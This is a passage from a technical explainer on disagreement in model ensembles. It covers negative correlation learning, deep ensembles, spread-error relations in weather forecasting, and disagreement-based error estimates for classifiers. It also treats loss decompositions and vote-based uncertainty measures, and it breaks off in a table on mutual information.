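Brown and Wyatt also used the decomposition to find bounds for λ, the strength of the penalty. If λ is above 1, the average member error has a negative weight, so making the members worse improves the score. Suppose two networks return 3 and 5 and the true value is 4. The ensemble error is 0 and the average member error is 1, so with λ = 1.2 the score is −0.2. If the networks move to −6 and 14, their mean is still 4, but the average member error is 100 and the score is −20. The score keeps improving as the networks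 move further apart, so λ needs an upper limit.

The limit on λ is a little higher if each network minimises only its own squared error plus penalty while the others stay fixed. When a network's output changes by one unit, the ensemble mean shifts by 1/n in the same direction, which weakens the reward for moving away from the mean. The network's error plus penalty then has a minimum only if λ is below n²/(n − 1)², which is about 1.56 for five networks and close to 1 for a hundred.

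When Brown and Wyatt took all this into account, they found significant reductions in error. In the experiments in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, the method also did significantly better than simple ensembles. It was competitive with several established techniques, including bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, and boosting, which trains each member on the mistakes of earlier ones.

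The penalty is not always necessary for a good ensemble. Duell, Fermin and Yao (2006), in *Diversity creation in local search for the evolution of neural network ensembles*, examined a program that evolves ensembles of classifiers and trains them with negative correlation learning. When the networks were trained independently, the ensembles were just as accurate and diverse. The essential mechanism was fitness sharing, which gives a network more credit for classifying an example correctly if few other networks can.

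Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, explain the penalty's effect by relating diversity to the model's capacity, or how freely it can fit the data. They describe diversity as a form of inverse regularisation, because rewarding disagreement increases capacity, whereas regularisation methods such as weight decay restrict it. Rewarding disagreement should therefore help an ensemble that is too rigid for its task and do little for one that can already fit its training examples almost perfectly.

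### Forcing disagreement in large networks

Modern image classifiers, which are far larger than the networks in these early experiments, can do that. People usually combine them in a deep ensemble, which is several copies of one network trained from different random starting parameters, and also use the ensemble to estimate uncertainty. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such ensembles improve if training encourages the copies to disagree.

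Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles, mostly of four networks each, on four collections of labelled images. The networks ranged from small ones such as ResNet 8, which has 8 layers, to large ones such as ResNet 18, which has 18. Because the networks output probabilities, the researchers replaced the squared error with classification losses, and measured diversity as the average loss of the members minus the loss of their averaged prediction. They tried four ways of rewarding or penalising disagreement.

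| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding disagreement | better in 73% of 86 ensembles | worse in 61% of 134 ensembles, no significant change in 29% |
| Penalising disagreement | worse in 56% of 82 ensembles | similar or better in 74% of 149 ensembles |

One of the four methods uses the same mixture as negative correlation learning, (1 − λ)ē + λe, with the classification loss in place of the squared error. Abe and colleagues used it to train an ensemble of three copies of ResNet 18 on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. The ensemble's accuracy was 71.49% with ordinary training (λ = 0), 71.10% with λ = 0.5, and 70.16% with λ = 0.9. Slightly penalizing disagreement (λ = −0.1) gave 71.37%. These differences are small, but the ensemble did worse as training rewarded disagreement more.

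Their explanation is that most predictions of a large classifier are both correct and confident, and disagreement can only make those predictions worse. Suppose four networks each give the right class a probability of 0.99. Since no probability can exceed 1, they can disagree much only if at least one goes lower. If one drops to 0.6, the average falls to about 0.89. Numerical predictions have no such ceiling, so one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

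To check this, they looked at the images on which the reward had caused the most disagreement, and found that an ordinarily trained ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. The training could not distinguish in advance between right and wrong predictions, so it increased disagreement on both. This happened with small networks too, but small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so they can gain more from added disagreement.

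If the explanation is right, large networks that predict numbers should not have this problem. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles of such networks can benefit from a reward for disagreement. Their main result therefore applies to classifiers and doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues' findings on numerical predictions. It is less clear why penalising disagreement did so little harm to large classifiers. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty may reduce variance in the same way as making the networks larger, but they did not test this.

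Abe and colleagues also studied disagreement that doesn't make the individual networks less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby had recommended mixing different types of model, so Abe and colleagues used 31 network designs for one image collection and 92 for ImageNet. They formed well over a thousand ensembles of four networks with similar accuracy. Among ensembles with equally good members, those that mixed designs generally did better than those that used a single design, as expected from the decomposition. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks available, which made nearly identical predictions. Switching to better networks improved the ensemble far more than switching to more varied ones.

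### Ensembles that share most of their parameters

Training several large networks takes a lot of computation, so some recent methods build the ensemble members into a single network. The members share most of their parameters, and each has a small set of adjustments. As a result, the members may hardly differ. *LoMETab* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company CJ Logistics, cites a 2026 study in which the members of one such network, BatchEnsemble, became almost identical in some settings.

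Choi and colleagues' own design, LoMETab, is for data in tables, such as customer records. Each member multiplies the shared parameters by its own factors. The designer chooses the rank, which limits how complex the pattern of these factors can be, and how far from 1 the factors start. Training minimises the members' average loss, like negative correlation learning with λ = 0, and does not reward disagreement, so any disagreement comes from the network's structure and starting values.

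Choi and colleagues used Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity to measure how much the members differed on two regression datasets, California and Black Friday. They tested 32 members at 30 combinations of rank and starting factor size, averaged the results over 15 random starts, and divided the ambiguity by the variance of the true values to make the datasets comparable. With the smallest starting factors, the ambiguity stayed close to zero at every rank. With factors five times as large, it rose with the rank from about 0.001 to 0.016 on California and from about 0.0008 to 0.010 on Black Friday.

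Under the decomposition, an ambiguity of 0.016 means that the ensemble's squared error is lower than its members' average squared error by 1.6% of the variance of the true values. The ensemble's error generally fell as the starting factors grew, so ensembles of nearly identical members did worse. But the settings with the highest ambiguity did not always have the lowest error. The best settings also differed between datasets, and Choi and colleagues recommend tuning them for each dataset instead of making them as large as possible.

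Adding members was not a reliable alternative. Doubling TabM, an earlier network of this type, from 32 members to 64 made it worse on most datasets. LoMETab with 16 members matched or beat the 32-member TabM on most of them, usually by less than 2%. LoMETab's results are the best of five settings on each dataset, while TabM had only one, so the comparison probably favors LoMETab somewhat.

All these measurements concern the accuracy of the average prediction. Choi and colleagues leave open whether the extra disagreement in LoMETab would also make it better at estimating uncertainty or recognising unfamiliar inputs.

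## Does high disagreement mean the answer is wrong?

High disagreement proves that some members are wrong, but the ensemble's average can still be right. If one member predicts 2 and another predicts 9, at least one of them is off by 3.5 or more, even if the ensemble's average is exactly right.

People who use ensembles treat disagreement as a warning, and this is compatible with the decomposition, which subtracts the ambiguity from the average member error. The average member error changes from input to input, and it can rise by more than the ambiguity does. Suppose an ensemble has an average member error of 2 and an ambiguity of 1 on familiar inputs, and of 20 and 10 on unfamiliar ones. Its own error is then 1 on the familiar inputs and 10 on the unfamiliar ones, so error rises with disagreement. A second ensemble with the same average member error of 20 on the unfamiliar inputs but an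 ambiguity of 15 would have an error of only 5. More disagreement therefore means a smaller error when comparing ensembles whose members are equally accurate, but it can still accompany a larger error when comparing the inputs given to one ensemble.

How bad a sign it is depends on how the members' errors relate to each other. Take two inputs on which the true value is 5:

| Members' predictions | Mean | Average member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
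|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 9 |

The members are about equally inaccurate on both inputs. On the first, two are too low and one is too high, and the errors cancel exactly. On the second, all three are too high, so averaging hardly helps. Anyone who trusted the ensemble more when its members agreed would therefore trust its wrong answer on the second input over its correct answer on the first.

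The ambiguity is a lower bound on the average member error, but it puts no limit on the ensemble error. For the predictions 2, 4 and 9, the average member error is at least 8.67 whatever the truth is, while the ensemble error would be 0 if the truth were 5 and 100 if it were 15. The lower bound can also be too loose to be useful. For 7, 8 and 9 it is only 0.67, but the average member error would be 9.67 if the truth were 5. Krogh and Vedelsby warned that "a low ambiguity does not necessarily imply a low error."

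Krogh and Vedelsby expected the ambiguity, their measure of disagreement, to follow the error to some extent. If all the networks fit the same training examples closely, they are accurate and agree near those examples. A large ambiguity therefore indicates an input some distance from the training data, where errors are more likely. In their square-wave experiment, they describe the correlation between error and ambiguity as "quite strong, although not perfect". This is a reason to expect more errors where networks disagree, but it doesn't show how large the errors will be.

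### When the truth behaves like another member

To estimate the size of the error from the size of the disagreement, we must also assume that the truth behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. Statisticians say that the truth is then exchangeable with the members, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the statistics. Under this assumption, a member is on average as far from the truth as it is from another member.

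To derive the formula, suppose that the ensemble has n members with equal weights, and let D be the expected squared difference between two members.

1. The truth differs from each member by the same amount as another member would, so the expected average member error is D.
2. The ambiguity is a sum over pairs of members, as shown earlier. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the squared difference of each pair has a weight of 1/n². The expected ambiguity is therefore D(n − 1)/2n.
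3. Subtracting the ambiguity from the average member error gives an expected ensemble error of D(n + 1)/2n.

Dividing the third result by the second gives

expected ensemble error = (n + 1)/(n − 1) × expected ambiguity.

The factor is 3 for two members, 2 for three, 1.5 for five and about 1.22 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the ensemble grows. The three-member ensemble that predicted 2, 4 and 9 had an ambiguity of 8.67, so the formula gives an expected error of 17.33, but the actual error was 0. For the ensemble that predicted 7, 8 and 9, the expected error is 1.33, but the actual error was 9. These two inputs don't refute the formula, because it describes an average, but they show how far off it can be in a single case.

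The assumption is stronger than it looks. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (Gallant and Wilson, 2026) splits each member's error into a part b that all members share and an individual deviation, with variance σ², from the randomness in training. The shared part cancels when one member is subtracted from another, so it doesn't affect disagreement. If the deviations are independent, the covariance in Ueda and Nakano's formula is zero, so the expected ambiguity is (1 − 1/n)σ² and the expected ensemble error is b² + σ²/n.

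In a large ensemble, the ambiguity is almost entirely σ² and the ensemble error is almost entirely b². The formula then works only if b², which reflects the error the networks share, is on average about as large as σ², which reflects the differences between them, and training does not guarantee this.

### Spread and error in weather forecasts

Meteorologists have used this relation for decades. They run a weather model many times, usually from slightly different starting conditions, and use the spread of the forecasts to measure uncertainty. Rodwell, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, explains that in a reliable system the truth can count as another member, so over many forecasts the average error equals the average spread.

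The usual meteorological formula has a different factor because forecasters divide the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, which makes their variance larger than the ambiguity by a factor of n/(n − 1). The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is then (n + 1)/n times this variance. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, note that an earlier version of the result assumed independent members, but exchangeability is enough. They credit one proof to Fortin and colleagues (2014). The evaluations of two machine-learning weather models, *GenCast* (2023) and *FourCastNet 3* (2025), use the same factor. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026), which studies a simplified model of the atmosphere, gives the square root of the version with the factor (n + 1)/(n − 1).

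Weather forecasters learn the true value within days, so they can check whether spread and error match. Passing this check doesn't prove that an ensemble is reliable, however. As Dirkson and Buehner explain, the truth can only behave like another member if three conditions hold:

- The members and the truth have the same long-run mean.
- They have the same long-run variance.
- A member varies together with the truth as closely as it does with another member.

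An ensemble can violate two or three of these conditions and still have a variance that matches its squared error, because the violations can cancel. In one of Dirkson and Buehner's simulations, the truth has a long-run variance of 1, while each member has a variance of 4. The covariance is 3.3 between two members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The members' variance around their mean is 4 − 3.3 = 0.7. For a large ensemble, the squared error of the mean is also 1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.7.

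The ensemble's spread matches its error perfectly, but its forecasts are exaggerated. When it predicts unusual weather, the actual weather tends to be closer to normal than most members predict, and it predicts extreme events too often. Dirkson and Buehner warn that adjusting an ensemble until its spread matches its error can make its forecasts worse.

### Why the spread says little about a single forecast

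Even when an ensemble satisfies all three conditions, its error on a particular day is hard to predict. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) point out in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that the correlation between spread and accuracy need not be high even for a perfect ensemble. The spread only determines the typical size of the error, and the actual error may be much smaller or larger.

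If the error of the ensemble mean follows a bell curve whose standard deviation equals the spread, a day with twice the spread of another will have the larger error only about 70% of the time. The figure is 56% for a day with 1.2 times the spread and 87% for a day with five times the spread. This fits Whitaker and Loughe's expectation that spread is most useful when it is much larger or smaller than usual, and that spread and error correlate more strongly where the spread changes a lot from day to day.

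A correlation with error well below 1 is therefore not enough reason to reject a measure of disagreement. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) suggests comparing the correlation with the highest value theoretically possible for the ensemble. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes that a forecast of uncertainty should itself be probabilistic, because the error varies considerably even among perfectly reliable forecasts with the same spread.

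The spread of a small ensemble is also partly luck. With five independent draws from a bell curve, the estimated variance has a standard deviation of about 71% of the true variance, compared with about 20% for fifty draws. Some inputs will therefore show high disagreement among five members only by chance, without unusually high error. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) examines how this noise makes the measured relation between spread and squared error flatter than the real one. A weak relation in a test with five networks may be partly due to the small number of networks.

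### Disagreement between two classifiers

Classifiers have a similar relation, with a simpler measure of disagreement. The disagreement rate of two networks is the fraction of inputs they label differently. If this rate equals a network's error rate, one can measure the error rate without knowing the correct labels.

In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal found that networks trained on separate sets of data disagreed with each other at nearly the same rate as they made mistakes. There is no obvious reason why the two rates should be equal. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never make a mistake on the same input. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues then found nearly the same for networks trained on the same data. This was surprising,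 since networks that have seen the same examples should agree more often.

In one experiment they trained copies of an image classifier on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied what differed between the copies:

| Difference between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
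| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

With the same training data, disagreement underestimated the error by about three percentage points, which is still close for a method that uses no test labels.

Nakkiran and Bansal found many images on which networks disagree more often than they err, and many others on which the reverse is true. These differences roughly cancel over the whole collection, so the overall rates of disagreement and error are about equal. The images therefore don't divide neatly into ones so easy that all the networks get them right and ones so hard that the networks guess at random. If they did, the two rates would be equal on every image, because a random guess matches the truth as rarely as it matches another random guess.

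Jiang and colleagues proved that they must cancel if the ensemble is calibrated. Here the ensemble is a very large number of trained networks that each vote on every image. It is calibrated if, among all the images on which a class gets 80% of the votes, that class is correct for 80%, and the same holds for every other vote share.

Take the images on which 80% of the networks vote "cat" and 20% vote "dog". Two random networks disagree if one votes "cat" and the other "dog", which has a probability of

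0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these images show cats, on which a randomly chosen network has a 20% chance of being wrong. The other 20% show dogs, on which it has an 80% chance of being wrong. Its overall error rate is therefore also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If only 60% of the images show cats but the votes are the same, the disagreement rate is still 0.32, but the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44.

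The error rate in this result is for an average network, not the ensemble's vote. In the calibrated case, the ensemble votes "cat" on all of these images and is wrong on 20% of them, while the average network is wrong on 32%. Disagreement is again more closely related to the members' errors than to the error of their combined answer.

Real ensembles are only approximately calibrated, so Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between the two rates can't be larger than a particular measure of calibration error. In the experiments in the table, the gaps were 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points, while the limits set by the calibration error were 4.4 to 10.1. The limit is loose, but the set-ups with larger calibration errors did have larger gaps. The theory concerns the average over many networks, so it doesn't explain why a single pair was usually enough to estimate the error in practice.

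The relation sometimes also holds on unfamiliar data. Jiang and colleagues trained each network on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on all four. If the networks had first been trained on ImageNet, disagreement approximately matched error for most combinations. It did not when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

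### The circularity objection

It is hard to know in advance whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data, because checking requires labels for that data, and with labels one could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, make it their main objection and call the approach circular. They also give a much shorter proof that the disagreement rate equals the error rate under calibration. The disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble would have if its own probabilities were correct, and calibration is the assumption that they are correct in the relevant sense.

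Their objection would matter less if calibration were stable, because one could check it once and rely on it afterwards. To test this, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but includes images from another source. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it got worse as disagreement increased. The assumption of calibration was therefore least reliable for high-disagreement inputs, which people are most concerned about.

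Kirsch and Gal still found that the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement. The relation seems to hold up better than the theory behind it. The hospital from the earlier example could reasonably use disagreement to detect that its networks are making more errors on images from a new scanner. But if the networks disagree on 8% of those images, the hospital shouldn't report an error rate of 8% until a specialist has labelled some of them.

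### Deep ensembles as uncertainty estimates

Much of the recent interest in disagreement comes from deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017 for estimating uncertainty. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), they found that five networks did significantly better than one, but that using more than ten brought little further improvement.

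Single networks are usually overconfident, and averaging the probabilities from several networks lowers confidence where they disagree. Jiang and colleagues report that several studies found such ensembles tend to be well calibrated without further adjustment. This calibration doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar data. Kirsch and Gal say their results are consistent with those of Ovadia and colleagues, who tested uncertainty estimates on changed data in 2019.

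An ensemble of five networks also takes about five times as much computation as one. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues questioned whether this is worthwhile, since one larger network may do as well. The theory of Jiang and colleagues gives this some support, because it applies to any classifier with calibrated probabilities, including a single network. Such a network's own probabilities could give an estimate of its error rate, without a second network for comparison. The case for an ensemble then depends on whether it is better calibrated than a single network that uses the same amount of computation, or whether its disagreement contains information that is not available with less computation.

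### A test on river flow

Gallant and Wilson (October 2026) tested whether disagreement measures the size of errors and whether it ranks them. They trained ten networks to predict daily river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada, using the previous year's temperature and precipitation. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their starting parameters and the order of the examples. They were trained on flows from 1980 to 2005 and tested on flows from 2013 to 2022.

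They divided the standard deviation of the errors by the spread, adjusted for the number of networks so that the ratio would be 1 if the true flow were distributed like an eleventh network's prediction. The ratio was above 1 in every catchment. It was about 2.1 for the lowest tenth of predicted flows, 4.3 for the highest tenth, and about 18 on the 603 occasions when a river rose above its highest level in the training record.

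Part of this gap comes from random variation in the flow and errors in measuring it, which increase the ratio even if the spread is otherwise ideal. Measurements of extreme flows are especially uncertain. Gallant and Wilson therefore put more weight on the growth of the ratio than on its absolute size. They argue that measurement errors, which are typically within 10% to 20% at high flows, can't explain the growth by themselves. The figure of 18 needs particular caution because it comes from grouping days by the flow that actually occurred, which tends to select days on which the networks predicted too little. When Gallant and Wilson grouped days by predicted flow, the ratio in the top tenth was 4.3 instead of 5.8.

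The spread was much better at ranking errors. Gallant and Wilson removed the 10% of predictions with the highest value of a signal and measured how much the root mean squared error of the remaining predictions fell:

| Signal used to remove 10% of predictions | Fall in error, all days | Fall in error, top tenth of observed flows |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the ten networks | 71% | 39% |
| Predicted flow alone | 65% | 33% |
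| Actual error (the best possible) | 86% | 79% |

Removing predictions at random made practically no difference. Removing them by spread did well by comparison, but mostly because errors are larger when rivers are high. Removing the highest flows predicted by a single network would have worked nearly as well. The ranking by spread was also much weaker among the high flows, where a warning would be most useful.

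Good ranking didn't mean the spread was the right size, either. The catchments where the spread ranked errors best had, if anything, slightly higher ratios than the others. Multiplying the spread by a constant wouldn't fix this, because the errors grew faster than the spread. Over most of the range, when the spread doubled, errors were about 2.5 times as large. Gallant and Wilson recommend a correction that depends on the flow, but it has to be fitted to past floods, and the training record contains none as large as the 603 on which the spread was most misleading.

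## How is disagreement measured for classes, probabilities and text?

The river-flow networks output numbers, so their disagreement could be measured as a variance. A classifier outputs a class or a probability for each class, and a language model outputs text. Krogh and Vedelsby's formula holds only for squared error and the weighted mean, so it doesn't apply unchanged to these outputs. With other measures of error, the gain from combining the members may depend on the right answer, in which case the members' outputs alone aren't enough to calculate it.

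### Log loss and the geometric mean

The usual measure of error for probabilities is the log loss. If a model assigns probability p to the true outcome, its log loss is −ln p, which is 0 for p = 1, about 0.69 for p = 0.5 and about 4.6 for p = 0.01.

Suppose two weather models put the probability of rain at 0.9 and 0.4. We can combine them using the arithmetic mean, which is 0.65, or the normalized geometric mean. With equal weights, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 for rain and √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.245 for dry weather. These add up to only 0.845, so we divide both by 0.845 and get 0.71 for rain and 0.29 for dry weather.

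| Log loss | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two models | 0.51 | 1.41 |
| Geometric mean | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| Gain from the geometric mean | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| Gain from the arithmetic mean | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The geometric mean lowers the loss by 0.17 whether or not it rains, so we can calculate this gain in advance, while the gain from the arithmetic mean depends on the outcome.

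To see why, write Pᵢ(y) for the probability that member i gives to outcome y. The normalized geometric mean is

P̄(y) = P₁(y)^w₁ × P₂(y)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(y)^wₙ / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible outcomes, 0.845 in the example. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−ln P̄(y) = Σ wᵢ(−ln Pᵢ(y)) − (−ln Z).

The left side is the ensemble's loss, the sum is the average member loss, and −ln Z replaces the ambiguity. Z is a sum over all outcomes, so it doesn't depend on which one occurs. It also can't exceed 1, because a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the arithmetic means add up to 1. So −ln Z is never negative, and the ensemble's loss is never higher than the average member loss.

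Heskes published this result in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, a few years after Krogh and Vedelsby's paper. He writes the ambiguity as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the combined prediction to the members. Each divergence is the extra log loss expected from using that member's probabilities if the outcomes followed the combined ones. Heskes also shows that Krogh and Vedelsby's formula is a special case. If each network's output is the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, the normalized geometric mean of the curves is another bell curve centred on the average output, and the divergence between two curves is proportional to the squared distance between their centres.

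Deep ensembles usually combine their members' probabilities with the arithmetic mean. The gain is then the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true outcome, so calculating it requires a label. In the example, it is ln(0.65/0.6) = 0.08 for rain and ln(0.35/0.245) = 0.36 for dry weather. The gain is never negative, so this ensemble can't do worse than its average member either.

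Having a disagreement term that needs no labels is not a reason to expect better predictions. In the example, the geometric mean does better if it rains and the arithmetic mean does better if it stays dry. One weakness of the geometric mean, which Heskes mentions, is that if any member gives an outcome a probability of zero, so does the ensemble.

The main practical benefit is that unlabelled data become useful again. *Combining Predictors* (Hansen, 2000) describes a method Hansen developed with Krogh that uses unlabelled data to estimate the generalization error of an ensemble combined by geometric mean, so all the labelled examples remain available for training.

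### Other losses

Wood and colleagues extend the decomposition to a large family of losses called Bregman divergences. Take any smooth function φ that curves upwards, and draw the tangent to it at the prediction q. The divergence is the height of the curve above this tangent at the true value y:

B(y, q) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q),

where φ′ is the slope of the curve. If φ(q) = q², this works out as (y − q)², the squared error. Other choices of φ give the log loss and the Poisson loss, which suits counts such as the number of emergency calls in an hour.

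Each of these losses has its own rule for combining predictions. Find the slope of φ at every member's prediction, average the slopes, and take the point where the curve has that average slope. For the squared error this point is the ordinary mean, and for the log loss it is the normalized geometric mean. Calling the combined prediction V̄, Wood and colleagues prove that

B(y, V̄) = average of B(y, Vᵢ) − average of B(V̄, Vᵢ).

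The last term does not depend on y. Each member's loss multiplies y by the slope at that member's prediction, so the average loss multiplies y by the average slope. The ensemble's loss multiplies y by the slope at V̄, which is defined to equal the average slope, so the two products cancel.

Suppose two models predict 2 and 8 emergency calls. Under the Poisson loss, the combined prediction is their geometric mean, 4. If 4 calls come in, the average member loss is 1 and the ensemble loss is 0. If 10 come in, the average member loss is 4.16 and the ensemble loss is 3.16. The difference is 1 in both cases.

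Some losses outside this family allow only a weaker result. Audhkhasi and colleagues keep the weighted mean and cover any loss with a continuous second derivative. They get an upper bound on the ensemble's loss rather than an equation, and the bound is loose when the members are far from the truth. Their diversity term includes a factor that generally depends on the true value, although they describe the term as computable without labels. For squared error, the factor is 1 and their result reduces to Krogh and Vedelsby's.

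The choice of loss also matters for classifiers that return a score, positive for one class and negative for the other. Wood, Mu and Brown (2022), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, show that averaging the scores gives a disagreement term that doesn't depend on the correct class for the logistic loss, but not for the exponential loss, which the boosting method AdaBoost minimises. The term is label-free if the slopes of the loss at a score and at its negative add up to the same constant for every score. Otherwise, the same spread of scores has a different effect depending on which class is correct.

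### Managing diversity

Averaging the new decomposition over possible training sets gives

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity,

plus noise in the labels, where diversity is the expected ambiguity. Wood and colleagues conclude from this that designers should manage diversity, not maximize it, because most changes to the members affect all three terms, as they do with the squared error.

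They illustrate this with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units were much more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100 hidden units. The ensembles of larger networks still performed better, because the larger networks' lower bias and variance outweighed the loss of diversity.

Another of their experiments shows why it is easy to overestimate diversity's importance. When they added more members of the same kind to the digit ensembles, diversity explained over 99% of the variation in how far the ensemble outperformed its average member. This is expected, because adding members leaves the average bias and variance unchanged. When they instead kept the ensemble at ten decision trees and varied their depth, diversity explained only about 59%. A strong correlation between diversity and improvement may therefore appear only because the experiment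 held other factors constant.

### When disagreement hurts a vote

If members return only a class, the simplest measure of error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Suppose three classifiers label a photograph "cat" and two label it "dog":

| | If it shows a cat | If it shows a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Average member error | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Error of the majority vote | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from voting | 0.4 | −0.4 |

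The votes are the same in both columns, so no formula that uses only the votes can give both gains. The ensemble discards the two votes for "dog", which is harmless if the majority is right but loses two correct answers if it is wrong.

Wood and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers avoids this. Suppose the combined answer is "cat", however it was chosen. If the photograph shows a cat, the gain is the share of members that said something else. If it shows a dog, the gain is minus the share that said "dog". These gains are equal only when both are zero, which requires every member to have said "cat".

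With two classes, the gain is equal in size to the share of members that voted against the majority. It is positive when the majority is right and negative when the majority is wrong, and Brown and Kuncheva (2010) called these two cases good and bad diversity. Zhou and colleagues explain that the error of a majority vote is the average member error minus the good diversity plus the bad diversity. *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?* (Bian and Chen, 2019) gives a similar decomposition for weighted votes.

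The balance between good and bad diversity can matter a great deal. Suppose three classifiers each label six out of ten photographs correctly, with two possible classes. Their correct answers could be distributed in several ways:

| Who is right | Photographs with a split vote | Correct majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| All three on the same 6 photographs | 0 | 6 |
| Exactly two on 9 photographs, nobody on 1 | 9 | 9 |
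| All three on 4 photographs, only one on 6 | 6 | 4 |

Every classifier is 60% accurate in each case, but the accuracy of the majority vote ranges from 40% to 90% of the photographs. The classifiers disagree more in the last row than in the first, and the majority vote is less accurate.

Disagreement more reliably improves a majority vote when the members err independently and each is right more than half the time. Five such classifiers, each 60% accurate, reach about 68% accuracy by voting. If each is right only 40% of the time on a two-class problem, voting lowers the accuracy to about 32%.

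### Turning votes into numbers

The original decomposition can still apply to votes if we write each answer as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the position for that answer and 0s elsewhere. With possible answers A, B and C, a vote for A becomes (1, 0, 0). The average of these vectors is the list of vote shares. The squared error is the sum of the squared differences in the three positions, and since the decomposition holds in each position, it also holds for the sum.

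Suppose ten samples from a language model give 6 votes for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The vote shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each one-hot vector has a squared length of 1, so the ambiguity is

a = 1 − Σp² = 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54,

where p stands for each vote share in turn. This is also the probability that two random draws from the votes differ, if the same vote can be drawn twice. The disagreement rate of 0.32 for the cat and dog photographs in the previous section was the same quantity.

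A wrong vote differs from the truth in two positions, so it has a squared error of 2. The decomposition then gives:

| True answer | Average member error | Ambiguity | Squared error of the vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| B | 1.40 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| C | 1.80 | 0.54 | 1.26 |

The ambiguity is 0.54 whichever answer is true. But the decomposition applies to the error of the vote shares, not the accuracy of the winning answer. If A is true, six of the ten votes are enough to make the winning answer right, but the shares have no error only if all ten votes are for A. If A is true and B is the only other answer, lowering A's share from 51% to 49% raises the squared error of the shares only from 0.48 to 0.52, but makes the winning answer wrong.

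This is consistent with the impossibility result for votes, because a label-free term exists for the error of the shares but not for the error of the winner. Someone who reports a language model's most frequent answer cannot use the value of 0.54 to work out how likely that answer is to be correct.

### Vote entropy

Another common measure of disagreement is vote entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the answers that received votes. It is 0 if all the votes agree and 1 bit if two answers have half each. The votes for A, B and C have an entropy of about 1.30 bits. Ten samples can never give more than 3.32 bits, the value for ten different answers, even if the model could produce thousands.

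The different measures don't always rank questions in the same order. Take two questions with ten votes each:

| Votes | Winning vote share | 1 − Σp² | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.77 bits |

By vote share, the first question is the more uncertain one. By the other two measures, it is the second.

One way to choose between measures comes from *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024), which measures uncertainty as the loss one would expect from the best available decision if one's own probabilities were correct. If we treat the vote shares as those probabilities, log loss gives entropy and the squared error of the shares gives 1 − Σp². If only the correctness of the chosen answer matters, the expected loss is 1 minus the winning vote share. The vote share therefore seems the natural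 measure for people who will act on the winning answer, though it is accurate only to the extent that the shares are correct probabilities.

### Mutual information

If the members output probabilities, entropy can separate their disagreement from the uncertainty that each of them reports. The mutual information is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the members. Each pair of models below gives an average probability of rain of 0.5:

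| Members' probabilities of rain | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
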